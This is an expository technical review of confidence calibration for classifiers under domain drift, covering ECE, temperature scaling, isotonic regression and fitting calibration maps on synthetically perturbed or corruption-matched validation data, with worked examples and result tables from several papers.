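# Fitting confidence calibration on synthetically perturbed data to prepare for domain drift

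## Confidence calibration, temperature scaling and the effect of drift

A classifier, which is a model that picks one answer from a fixed list, gives each answer a probability. The probability of the answer it picks is its confidence. The model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that out of 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 are right. If a hospital lets a model read scans alone above 95% confidence and sends the rest to a radiologist, patients depend on the model being right on at least 95% of the scans it reads alone.

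Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, counted neural networks among the methods whose probabilities needed little correction. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the much deeper networks then in use were more accurate but badly overconfident. They suggested a plausible cause, though they did not claim to have proved it. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence in those answers, and accuracy on new examples need not keep up. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, saw this in image classifiers and in a language model, Llama3-8B, during fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions: calibration was best early on, then worsened while accuracy barely changed.

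### Measuring the gap

A single answer is right or wrong, never 80% right, so calibration only shows up in groups. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for how many of the $n$ answers each bin $B_m$ holds:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

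Here is an invented case with five bins. A model has answered 100 questions and got 62 right.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 15 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.022 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.070 |

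The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 11.4%. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is 94% confident and 80% accurate. The figure depends somewhat on how the answers are binned, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out, and a bin with very few answers will show a gap by chance alone.

### Temperature scaling

The cheapest repair leaves the trained model as it is and adjusts its output with a calibration map, a function from raw confidence to corrected confidence. Before a classifier produces probabilities it produces one raw score per class, the logits $z$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and temperature scaling divides every logit by a single positive number $T$ first:

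$$p_k = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Take three classes A, B and C with logits 4, 2 and 1. At $T=1$, which changes nothing, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. At $T=2$, the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. The model still answers A, but its confidence falls from 84% to 63%. Dividing the logits by a positive $T$ never reorders them, so temperature scaling can't change the model's answers or its accuracy. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proved that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits with this property.

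Guo and colleagues chose the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood on a validation set, which is labelled data held back from training. This loss is the average, over the validation examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. In the three-class example, moving from $T=1$ to $T=2$ adds 0.29 to an example's loss when A is the correct label, and subtracts 0.71 when B is correct and 1.21 when C is. The best $T$ therefore depends on how often the model errs. If every validation example had these same logits, the best temperature would be 1 if A were correct about 84% of the time, B 11% and C 4%. It would be 2 if the shares were 63%, 23% and 14%. This is why some researchers fit $T$ on deliberately corrupted validation data, where the model makes more mistakes and the fitted temperature is higher.

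The temperature is easy to fit. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss is convex in $1/T$ and has a single minimum as long as the validation set contains at least one mistake. Without any mistakes, the loss keeps falling as $T$ shrinks towards zero, and the fit pushes every confidence towards 100%. A small validation set can contain no mistakes by chance, and one guard against this problem is to forbid temperatures below 1.

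Temperature scaling is crude, but it works well on data like the validation set. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, one network's ECE fell from 6.3% to 2.0%. They also tested the method on text, using the small networks of the time. ECE fell from 8.0% to 4.1% on sorting newsgroup posts by topic and from 6.6% to 1.8% on judging whether a film review was favourable.

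Chatbot users may know temperature as a setting that makes the output more or less random. Temperature scaling uses the same arithmetic, but the temperature is fitted to labels instead of chosen by hand. For language models, Mattei and Loureiro distinguish the calibration of the next token (the next word or piece of a word) from the calibration of whole answers to questions. Whole answers matter here because readers rely on them.

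### Isotonic regression

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number, so if a model is overconfident near 90% and underconfident near 40%, no temperature fixes both. Isotonic regression can, because it only requires that a higher raw confidence never gets a lower corrected one. It picks the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error against the outcomes, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

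For example, suppose isotonic regression is fitted to five validation answers with raw confidences 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which turn out wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The fitted confidence cannot fall as raw confidence rises, but the answer at 0.6 is right and the one at 0.7 is wrong, so the fit pools those two at their average of 0.5. The resulting map sends 0.5 to 0, both 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.5, and both 0.8 and 0.9 to 1. Its calibration error on these five answers is exactly zero. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2023) points out that this is true in general for the data used in the fit, so it is no evidence of quality. Based on two correct answers, this map would assign 100% confidence to every later answer with a raw confidence of 0.8 or 0.9.

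According to *Probability calibration*, a chapter in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, isotonic regression is safe to use with more than roughly 1,000 examples. With several classes, unlike temperature scaling, it can change which class is predicted, because the standard method fits a separate map for each class against all the others and then rescales the results to sum to one. If the raw probabilities are 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B, and A's map lowers 0.50 to 0.40 while B's map leaves 0.45 unchanged, the prediction changes from A to B. Guo and colleagues found that such changes tended to reduce accuracy. In their tests, isotonic regression was worse calibrated than temperature scaling on the CIFAR-100 network, with an ECE of 5.0% against 1.3%, but slightly better calibrated on both film-review tasks.

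### Why calibration alone is not enough

The model in the ECE example is right 62% of the time. If it reported 62% confidence on every question, all its answers would fall in one bin, confidence and accuracy there would match, and its ECE would be zero. But the confidence scores wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check, because they would all be the same.

Weather forecasters have long called this case climatology, which means always forecasting the long-run average. It lacks sharpness, which is how far the confidences spread from the average accuracy towards 0 and 1. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposed that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible subject to being calibrated. Calibration is required because sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a wildly overconfident model is also very sharp.

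A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even when its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training language models to state the probability that their answer to a maths problem is correct. On a model with 30 billion parameters, one method had an ECE of 0.023, but a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 51% of the time, barely better than chance. The method that *CALIBER* proposes had an ECE of 0.022 and gave the right answer higher confidence 80% of the time.

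Two other scores catch the problem. Write $p_i$ for the confidence of answer $i$, and $c_i$ for its outcome, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference between them, and log loss is the negative log-likelihood again, applied to whether the answer was right:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - c_i)^2 \qquad \mathrm{Log\ loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[c_i \ln p_i + (1-c_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

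Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. A model that reports 90% confidence on half the questions and 34% on the other half, and is right exactly that often in each half, has the same 62% accuracy and zero ECE as the constant 62% model. The sharper model has a Brier score of 0.157 and a log loss of 0.483, compared with 0.236 and 0.664 for the constant model. The two scores differ mostly in how they penalize confident errors. A wrong answer at 99% confidence adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the log-loss sum, and log loss has no upper limit.

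Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. But they mix calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. According to the scikit-learn manual, a model can improve its Brier score while its calibration gets worse, so it makes sense to read these scores alongside ECE.

### What happens when the inputs change

All of this depends on the assumption, stated by Guo and colleagues, that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. Such data are called in-domain. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was fitted on and the data it is used on, and domain drift is a shift that grows gradually.

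The three-class example shows how drift harms calibration. Suppose $T=1$ was correct on the validation set, where A was the right answer 84% of the time. If new inputs produce the same logits but A is right only 63% of the time, confidence stays at 84% and the model is overconfident by 21 percentage points. Only new labels would reveal the error. A temperature of 2 would have been correct for the new inputs, but it would have made predictions less sharp and left the model underconfident on the old inputs.

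Researchers study calibration under drift with two kinds of shift. A synthetic perturbation is a change that a program makes to existing inputs while keeping their labels, such as blurring a photograph or adding typos to a sentence. It takes little effort to produce, and the experimenter can increase its strength step by step. A natural shift arises in the world, for example when data come from a new hospital, a different group of users, another topic or a later year. Studying one requires collecting and labelling new data, and several things usually change at once. Most of the evidence on calibration under drift comes from synthetic perturbations of images, and how far it applies to natural shifts is a separate question.

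In the standard reference, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested image classifiers for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, with 16 types of corruption at five strengths. They also tested click prediction on advertising data from the company Criteo, simulating shift by replacing entries at random. Besides temperature scaling, they tried several methods that need more computation, including ensembles, which average the probabilities of ten separately trained networks. Calibration got worse with every method as the shift grew. The table gives the median ECE over the shifted versions of each dataset, followed by the upper quartile, which the worst quarter exceeded.

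| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.037 / 0.110 |
| ImageNet (images) | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.032 / 0.053 |
| Criteo (ad clicks) | 0.097 / 0.135 | 0.113 / 0.149 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

On images, a temperature fitted in-domain still beats no correction under shift, but it works much less well than it does in-domain, and ensembles stay better calibrated. On the advertising data, it made calibration worse. More flexible calibration maps can make calibration worse on images too. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, averaged over many perturbations of ImageNet and found that isotonic regression left one common network with an ECE of 0.142, against 0.130 with no correction.

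Ovadia and colleagues reported less on text. They trained a small network on ten newsgroup topics and tested it on posts from ten others. None of its answers could be right for those posts, so its probabilities should have become more spread out, but temperature scaling barely helped. They also mixed these posts with posts on the training topics and measured the accuracy of answers above a given confidence. Ensembles were clearly the most accurate on this test.

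*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Wiles and colleagues that larger models and larger pretraining datasets tend to improve calibration under shift, but recent language models can still become poorly calibrated when the domain changes. Finlay and colleagues trained models on maths and tested them on other subjects. The ECE of their best-calibrated 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.028 on maths to 0.093 on graduate-level science questions, 0.082 on trivia and 0.296 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The 30-billion-parameter model stayed at 0.025 on science but reached 0.111 on trivia and 0.399 on SimpleQA. Both models answered only about 5% of SimpleQA correctly, so nearly all of their calibration error there must be overconfidence.

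Those models learned to state their confidence during training, with no calibration map added afterwards. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested such maps on eight small language models acting as judges, each stating a probability that another model's answer was correct. They fitted a map on one task, such as arithmetic, and applied it to another, such as summarisation, for 448 combinations in all. Average ECE was 0.393 with no correction, 0.349 with isotonic regression and 0.281 with temperature scaling. Isotonic regression made the Brier score worse in 33% of the transfers and temperature scaling in 13%. Each fit used only 24 labelled examples, far too few for isotonic regression, and each test used only 24 answers, so the averages are more reliable than any single transfer. When they instead fitted the temperature on 16 labelled examples from the new task,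 average ECE fell to 0.254, the lowest of any method they tried but still a large error.

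## The view that generic noise prepares a model for unknown drift

In Afrin and Shihab's tests on language models, 16 labelled examples from the new task were enough to fit a better temperature. Before drift begins, a developer has no such examples, only clean data, which may not help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that, for one classifier of satellite images, a temperature fitted on clean data slightly raised the expected calibration error (ECE) under cloud cover, from 0.400 to 0.403.

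Tomani and colleagues proposed adding noise to the validation images and then fitting the calibration map as usual. This method doesn't change the network or require new labels.

### The argument and the algorithm

Calibrating a model for drift requires examples of drift, but it is hard to know which kind to use. Tomani and colleagues treat an image as a list of $D$ numbers, each of which drift can push up or down, so drift can go in $2^D$ directions and any distance along each. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so $D$ is 3,072 and $2^D$ has 925 digits. No validation set can sample every direction, so their method favours none and covers every distance, from clean images to images that the network can no longer recognise.

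The algorithm has five steps:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on the clean validation set, and compute chance accuracy, which is 1 divided by the number of classes.
2. Set ten evenly spaced accuracy targets from one to the other, both ends included.
3. For each target, add Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise independently to every pixel of every validation image, and search for the noise variance at which the network's accuracy hits the target.
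4. Pool the ten noisy copies of the validation set. Every image keeps its original label.
5. Fit any calibration map on the pool.

For a network that gets 91% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, the targets are 10% (chance), 19%, 28% and so on up to 91%. The search finds almost no noise for the 91% target and very heavy noise for the 10% one. Because the targets are evenly spaced in accuracy, a fragile network gets weaker noise than a robust one, and the pool's average accuracy is always halfway between clean and chance, here 50.5%.

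Using that halfway point assumes that the model will meet every level of drift equally often, with levels measured by lost accuracy. A single temperature then has to serve all of them. In the three-class example, a temperature of 1 was correct when the model was right 84% of the time, and 2 was correct when it was right 63% of the time. If half of the pool is of each kind and the logits are always the same, the best temperature is about 1.41, which gives 74% confidence, about 11 points too low for the first half and 11 points too high for the second. Real logits do change under noise, usually towards lower confidence, and this helps. It helps isotonic regression more, since a step function can lower some raw confidences a lot and others hardly at all.

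### Does the central limit theorem justify Gaussian noise?

Tomani and colleagues defend the choice of Gaussian noise "in the spirit of the central limit theorem". Under this theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities is approximately Gaussian if none of them dominates the rest. They reason that a complex real-world drift is the sum of many random changes to the image, so Gaussian noise should approximate it.

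Generic noise describes some kinds of drift fairly well. The grain in a photograph taken in poor light, for example, comes from many small independent disturbances at each pixel. But most of the drifts that motivate the paper are different. A new viewpoint or background is one large change. Rotating an image gives each pixel a new value that depends on what its neighbours showed before, rather than adding a random quantity to it.

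Even where many small changes do add up, the theorem does not justify the algorithm's separate assumption that the noise is independent for every pixel. For a whole image, the theorem implies that the summed changes are jointly Gaussian, with the same correlations between pixels as the individual changes had. Fog brightens neighbouring pixels together, and a sum of a thousand fog-like changes would still do so.

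The argument about directions has a similar gap, because in 3,072 dimensions, noise that favours no direction is usually almost perpendicular to any particular one. The cosine between a random direction and any fixed one (1 if they coincide, 0 if perpendicular) is typically about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018. So adding noise to a picture hardly ever moves it noticeably towards being foggy or rotated.

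Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, give evidence that training on generic noise can fail to prepare a model for other shifts, though they measured accuracy, not calibration. They compared image corruptions by spatial frequency, where low frequencies are broad patches of light and dark and high frequencies are fine detail. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, while fog and contrast changes are mostly in the low ones. Training on Gaussian noise made networks more accurate on noisy images and many blurred ones, but less accurate under fog and changed contrast. They then trained on random noise that had the same strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy on the test fog, which was also synthetic, fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest level and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the heaviest.

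I would not conclude from this that noise is useless for calibration.

A network trained on noisy images has to learn new features from them, but a calibration map takes only the logits as input. For the map to transfer, the noise must make the network about as overconfident as the real drift does at the same accuracy, but the noisy images need not resemble the drifted ones. Whether the noise does this is an empirical question, and the central limit theorem is irrelevant to it.

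### Results on drifted images

Tomani and colleagues tested eleven image classifiers, four on CIFAR-10 and seven on ImageNet. They fitted five calibration maps to each classifier, once on the clean validation set and once on the noisy pool. The maps were temperature scaling, isotonic regression, a combination of the two, an ensemble version of temperature scaling, and a version of isotonic regression that never changes the predicted class.

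For CIFAR-10, the test-time drift was nine geometric changes (rotations, shifts, zooms and a shear), none of which resembles pixel noise. Each was applied in ten steps, mostly until accuracy fell to chance. The ImageNet test used a standard set of image corruptions such as blur, snow and fog. The main text reports 19 of them, but the appendix lists 18 and omits Gaussian noise. The list does include shot, impulse and speckle noise, which are similar to the noise used in the fit, so the ImageNet test is a little easier for the method than "not seen during training" suggests.

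The table gives the mean ECE over all test perturbations for the two maps that this report follows.

| Network | No correction | Temperature, clean fit | Temperature, noisy fit | Isotonic, clean fit | Isotonic, noisy fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 VGG19 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet50 | 0.202 | 0.176 | 0.083 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet121 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.135 | 0.168 | 0.088 |
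| CIFAR-10 MobileNetv2 | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.107 | 0.165 | 0.079 |
| ImageNet ResNet50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet ResNet152 | 0.129 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.135 | 0.039 |
| ImageNet VGG19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |
| ImageNet DenseNet169 | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.133 | 0.045 |
| ImageNet EfficientNetB7 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.049 |
| ImageNet Xception | 0.205 | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.130 | 0.101 |
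| ImageNet MobileNetv2 | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.181 | 0.046 |

On CIFAR-10, fitting on noise cut the average ECE of the four networks from 0.159 to 0.095 with temperature scaling and from 0.175 to 0.077 with isotonic regression. This is the paper's best evidence that the noise need not resemble the drift, because pixel noise has very little in common with image rotation.

On ImageNet the average fell from 0.139 to 0.049 with isotonic regression, but only from 0.075 to 0.062 with temperature scaling. Part of the isotonic gain only made up for the clean fit, which was worse on average than no correction (0.113).

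The caption of the original table states that the perturbed validation set did better for all architectures, but it did worse in four of the 55 comparisons (five maps on each of eleven networks). Three of the four are on ImageNet. With ordinary temperature scaling, the error rose negligibly on ResNet50, from 0.049 to 0.050, but on VGG19 it rose from 0.045 to 0.093. With ensemble temperature scaling on VGG19, it rose from 0.047 to 0.075. The fourth is accuracy-preserving isotonic regression on Xception, where it rose from 0.076 to 0.101. For VGG19 and MobileNetv2 on ImageNet, the temperature fitted on noise was also worse than no calibration.

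A likely cause is that the noise was too strong for the ImageNet test. The pool includes noise strong enough to reduce accuracy to chance, which is 0.1% with 1,000 classes. The test corruptions are milder. At their maximum strength, a network with 74.5% accuracy on clean photographs still had an average accuracy of 22% over the 18 corruptions, and 57% for brightness. VGG19 was already fairly well calibrated under these corruptions, with an ECE of 0.057, so a temperature chosen for much stronger noise probably made it underconfident.

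Tomani and colleagues also computed the ECE in a way that makes a compromise temperature look better calibrated than it is. For each perturbation type, they pooled the test images at all strengths and took one ECE over the pool. Underconfidence on mildly changed images can then cancel overconfidence on badly changed ones when the two fall in the same bin. In the three-class example, a temperature of 1.41 would give a pooled ECE close to zero even though the confidence would be 11 points off on every input. For ImageNet, they also plot the error at each strength. Temperature scaling fitted on noise did well under heavy drift but was about as badly calibrated as the uncorrected network on clean and nearly clean images, whereas isotonic regression did well throughout.

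Isotonic regression has mixed results on other scores. Compared with no correction, fitting it on the noisy data improved the Brier score on all eleven networks but worsened the negative log-likelihood on ten of them (from 2.81 to 2.93 on ImageNet ResNet50). Isotonic regression can give a probability of zero or nearly zero to classes that the network did not choose, and negative log-likelihood penalizes this heavily when one of those classes is correct. This only matters to people who use the full list of probabilities, rather than just the confidence of the chosen answer.

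### The one natural shift

The paper's only non-synthetic drift comes from ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photographs that show everyday objects from unusual viewpoints, at odd angles and against new backgrounds. Of its 313 classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet. On those classes, for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, fitting on perturbed data gave a lower ECE than fitting on clean data with all five calibration maps. On the other 200 classes, it gave lower confidence, which is appropriate because no prediction can be right.

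This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers one network on one dataset and the results appear only as plots. It also doesn't show whether the temperature was well chosen or merely higher. The clean fits were overconfident on ObjectNet, so any moderate reduction in confidence would have improved the ECE.

### Whether Gaussian noise is special

Tomani and colleagues ran one experiment on this view, using VGG19 on CIFAR-10. They replaced the Gaussian noise with four corruptions from the standard set: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and increased colour saturation. They then tested on the same geometric changes as before.

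| Map | Clean fit | Four corruptions | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.158 | 0.102 | 0.053 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.152 | 0.096 | 0.057 |
| Temperature, then isotonic | 0.173 | 0.112 | 0.051 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.176 | 0.127 | 0.049 |
| Accuracy-preserving isotonic | 0.167 | 0.114 | 0.044 |

Gaussian noise gave the best results with every calibration map, usually by a factor of about two. The paper takes this as a sign that its noisy validation set represents generic drift.

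The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the two pools probably differed in strength as well as in kind. They increased the Gaussian noise until accuracy fell to chance, but they don't describe doing the same for the four corruptions. Most of the geometric changes in the test also went far enough to reduce accuracy to chance. If accuracy on a pool stayed well above chance, the fitted temperature would be too low for this test, whichever corruptions the pool contained. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) pooled validation images under a single corruption at rising strengths and found that the choice of corruption made little difference. Their result, also on images, suggests that strength explains most of the difference between the two pools' results here.

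If so, the method still depends on a guess about how bad future drift will be. In *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, a later paper with the same lead author, Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023) say that perturbing the validation set makes a strong assumption about future shifts, which may not hold. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) write in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that such a fit is only as good as the match between the perturbations and the shifts at test time.

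### Simulated shifts and the option to abstain

In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) also treat the drift as unknown, but they withhold unreliable confidence scores instead of looking for one correction for every input. They keep the original network fixed and train a second, small network, the selector, to recognise inputs on which the original network's confidence is unreliable.

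Abstaining classifiers usually reject the inputs with the lowest confidence, because those answers are most often wrong. Fisch and colleagues reject on other grounds. Their main example is a model that reads a CT scan and estimates the risk that the patient will develop lung cancer within six years. If a patient's true risk is 30% and the model says 30%, the estimate is uncertain about the outcome but correct as a probability, and a doctor can use it. The estimates to withhold are those that are off. The formal requirement, which they call selective calibration, is ordinary calibration restricted to accepted inputs:

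$$\Pr(\text{outcome occurs} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{input accepted}) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Suppose, to adapt a toy model of theirs, that 80% of scans come from a scanner on which the model is calibrated and 20% from another on which its risk estimates are 20 percentage points too low. On average, the estimates are 4 points too low. Rejecting low-confidence scans doesn't help, because both scanners produce every level of confidence. A selector that can tell the scanners apart eliminates the error by rejecting all scans from the second, but this reduces coverage, the share of inputs it accepts, to 80%.

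To train the selector, they need a loss that is high when it accepts badly calibrated inputs. Write $p_i$ for the confidence on input $i$, $c_i$ for the outcome (1 or 0), and $s_i$ for the selector's score, between 0 (reject) and 1 (accept). With the settings they used, the loss on $n$ examples is

$$\left(\frac{\lambda_1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-p_i)^2(c_j-p_j)^2\,s_i\,s_j\,k(p_i,p_j)\right)^{1/2}-\frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_i \ln s_i$$

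The function $k$ is close to 1 when two confidences are similar and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first term therefore grows when the selector accepts pairs of inputs with similar confidences whose outcomes are both far from those confidences. The second term stops the selector from rejecting everything, and the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the two terms. The first term is an upper bound on the calibration error and does not vanish when calibration is perfect. At 50% confidence, every outcome is 0.5 away however well calibrated the model is, so the loss also somewhat encourages rejecting inputs that are merely uncertain.

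In each training round, the algorithm simulates shifts by drawing 32 perturbations at random from a family that the developer has chosen for the task and applying each to its own batch of 1,024 training examples. It measures the calibration error on the accepted part of each batch and updates the selector using only the four batches with the largest errors. After the last round, it sets the acceptance threshold on unlabelled data so that the selector accepts the desired share of inputs. Fisch and colleagues recommend taking this data from the new domain if possible, and they used the unlabelled test inputs in their own tests. Their coverage figures therefore depend on access to the drifted inputs, which Tomani and colleagues' method doesn't need.

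The selector receives the first network's confidence and, in most cases, its full list of probabilities. It also receives several measures of how unusual the input is, such as its distance from the nearest training examples. This gives the selector a chance of working on shifts outside the family.

For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the perturbations came from AugMix, a procedure that chains image operations such as rotation and shearing at random strengths and mixes the results. The test used the standard corrupted versions of both datasets. For lung cancer, the perturbation was to resample the training data with random weights on its 33 hospitals, to imitate a change in the mix of patients and machines, without altering the scans themselves. The test set was 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, whose patients and types of scan differed from those in training.

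Averaged over coverage levels, calibration error on accepted inputs was 18–25% lower than with standard ways of abstaining, such as rejecting low-confidence inputs. On the image datasets, it was lower under every type of corruption. It was also lower on the lung cancer data, though that result was noisier, which Fisch and colleagues attribute to less data and a weaker family of perturbations. The cancer model was most confident about healthy patients, so rejecting low-confidence inputs excluded a disproportionate share of the patients who went on to develop cancer. The trained selector did this much less.

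Fisch and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on CIFAR-10. A selector trained only on clean images reduced calibration error under corruption somewhat, and adding the perturbations reduced it much further. Concentrating on the worst four batches helped only a little more. The choice of perturbation family therefore matters far more than the focus on worst cases, and Fisch and colleagues say that the method depends on it. AugMix is made for photographs, and they note that it does not carry over to other kinds of data and may not carry over to other image tasks.

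Abstention is also limited because it leaves the accepted confidences unchanged. If a network is 20 points overconfident on every input, no subset of its answers is well calibrated. In *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) therefore combined a selector with a fitted temperature and tested the pair on shifted images. One test used microscope images of cells from a different experimental batch, and the model had to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells had received. The other used corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The table gives the average calibration error, which is taken over coverage levels from 50% to 100% for methods with a selector.

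| Method | Cell images | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.308 | 0.071 |
| Temperature only | 0.055 | 0.041 |
| Temperature, then rejecting low confidence | 0.071 | 0.048 |
| Temperature, then a selector with the loss of Fisch and colleagues | 0.036 | 0.030 |

On the cell images, most of the improvement came from the temperature, and the selector added a smaller gain. Zollo and colleagues conclude that selection alone is not enough. That is fair as a general point, but Fisch and colleagues had also fitted a temperature on clean data before training the selector in their image experiments. In separate tests without shift, Fisch and colleagues' loss function sometimes made calibration worse, and a simpler one that Zollo and colleagues propose was more reliable.

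The selector also lowered accuracy on the cell images. The model was right on 27% of all inputs but only about 22% of the accepted ones, because the selector tended to reject the more confident answers, which were more often right.

The noise method is also poorly suited to the cell images because adding noise to validation data can only prepare a model for becoming less accurate. The shift in these images made the task easier, raising the network's accuracy from 18% on the validation batches to 27% on the new ones.

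## The view that synthetic data should be matched to the inputs that arrive

Tomani and colleagues cover every level of drift because they assume that a developer knows nothing about future inputs. Once the model is in use, the developer can learn something about the new inputs, even without labels, by measuring the model's confidence on them. If the model averaged 90% confidence on the validation set and averages 75% on this week's inputs, the inputs have probably become harder, and the size of the drop may show how much harder.

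Salvador and colleagues use this drop to choose which corrupted validation data to fit on. PseudoCal, a later method, discards the validation data and builds labelled examples from the new inputs. Both methods were tested only on images.

### Choosing the nearest level of corruption

Salvador and colleagues start with 5,000 labelled validation images. They make five more copies of the set, pixelated at five rising strengths, and fit a temperature on each of the six sets. A developer can do this in advance and store the six temperatures, along with the model's average confidence on each set. When a batch of new inputs arrives, three steps remain:

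1. Run the model on the batch and average its raw confidence.
2. Find the stored set with the closest average.
3. Divide the logits of the whole batch by that set's temperature.

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Validation set | Average raw confidence | Accuracy | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 85% | 1.2 |
| Level 1 | 86% | 78% | 1.3 |
| Level 2 | 81% | 70% | 1.5 |
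| Level 3 | 75% | 60% | 1.7 |
| Level 4 | 68% | 48% | 2.0 |
| Level 5 | 60% | 35% | 2.4 |

Suppose average confidence on the new batch is 77%. Level 3 is the closest set, 2 points away, and level 2 is 4 points away, so the method uses level 3's temperature of 1.7. If the batch is like level 3 in accuracy, the model gets about 60% of it right, and the new temperature lowers average confidence to roughly 60%. The clean temperature of 1.2 would have left confidence much too high.

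Salvador and colleagues also tried comparing the whole distribution of confidences instead of the average, but this made no significant difference. A random sample of 100 new images worked about as well as the full test set.

Their second method pools the six sets and fits one temperature on the pool. It needs no new inputs, so it is close to the Gaussian-noise method, with pixelation instead of noise. Their first method uses the same six sets, so comparing it with the second shows whether looking at the new inputs helps.

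The main alternative is importance weighting, an older method that uses unlabelled inputs without corrupting any data. It fits the temperature on clean validation data but gives each example $x$ the weight $q(x)/p(x)$, where $q(x)$ and $p(x)$ are how common such an input is in the new and old data. To estimate this ratio, the developer trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If old and new inputs hardly overlap, almost no validation example resembles the new inputs, and the weights become unreliable.

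### Whether matching helps

On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the pooled temperature did better than one fitted on clean data under heavy corruption, but worse under light corruption. The matched temperature did well under both, because the method can choose a nearly clean set when the images are nearly clean.

The harder tests used four other image collections. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected to resemble ImageNet as closely as possible. ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white drawings of the same 1,000 classes. Office-Home has 65 kinds of object in four styles (art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs), and the test transfers a network from each style to each of the others. In VisDA, the network learns from renderings of 3D models and then classifies photographs. The table gives the ECE in per cent, averaged over the three versions of ImageNet-V2,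 the twelve Office-Home transfers and six VisDA networks. CPCS and TransCal are forms of importance weighting.

| Method | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.63 | 22.29 | 13.95 | 22.81 |
| Temperature, clean fit | 3.06 | 16.09 | 13.89 | 23.04 |
| Temperature, pooled sets | 3.00 | 15.86 | 12.47 | 14.06 |
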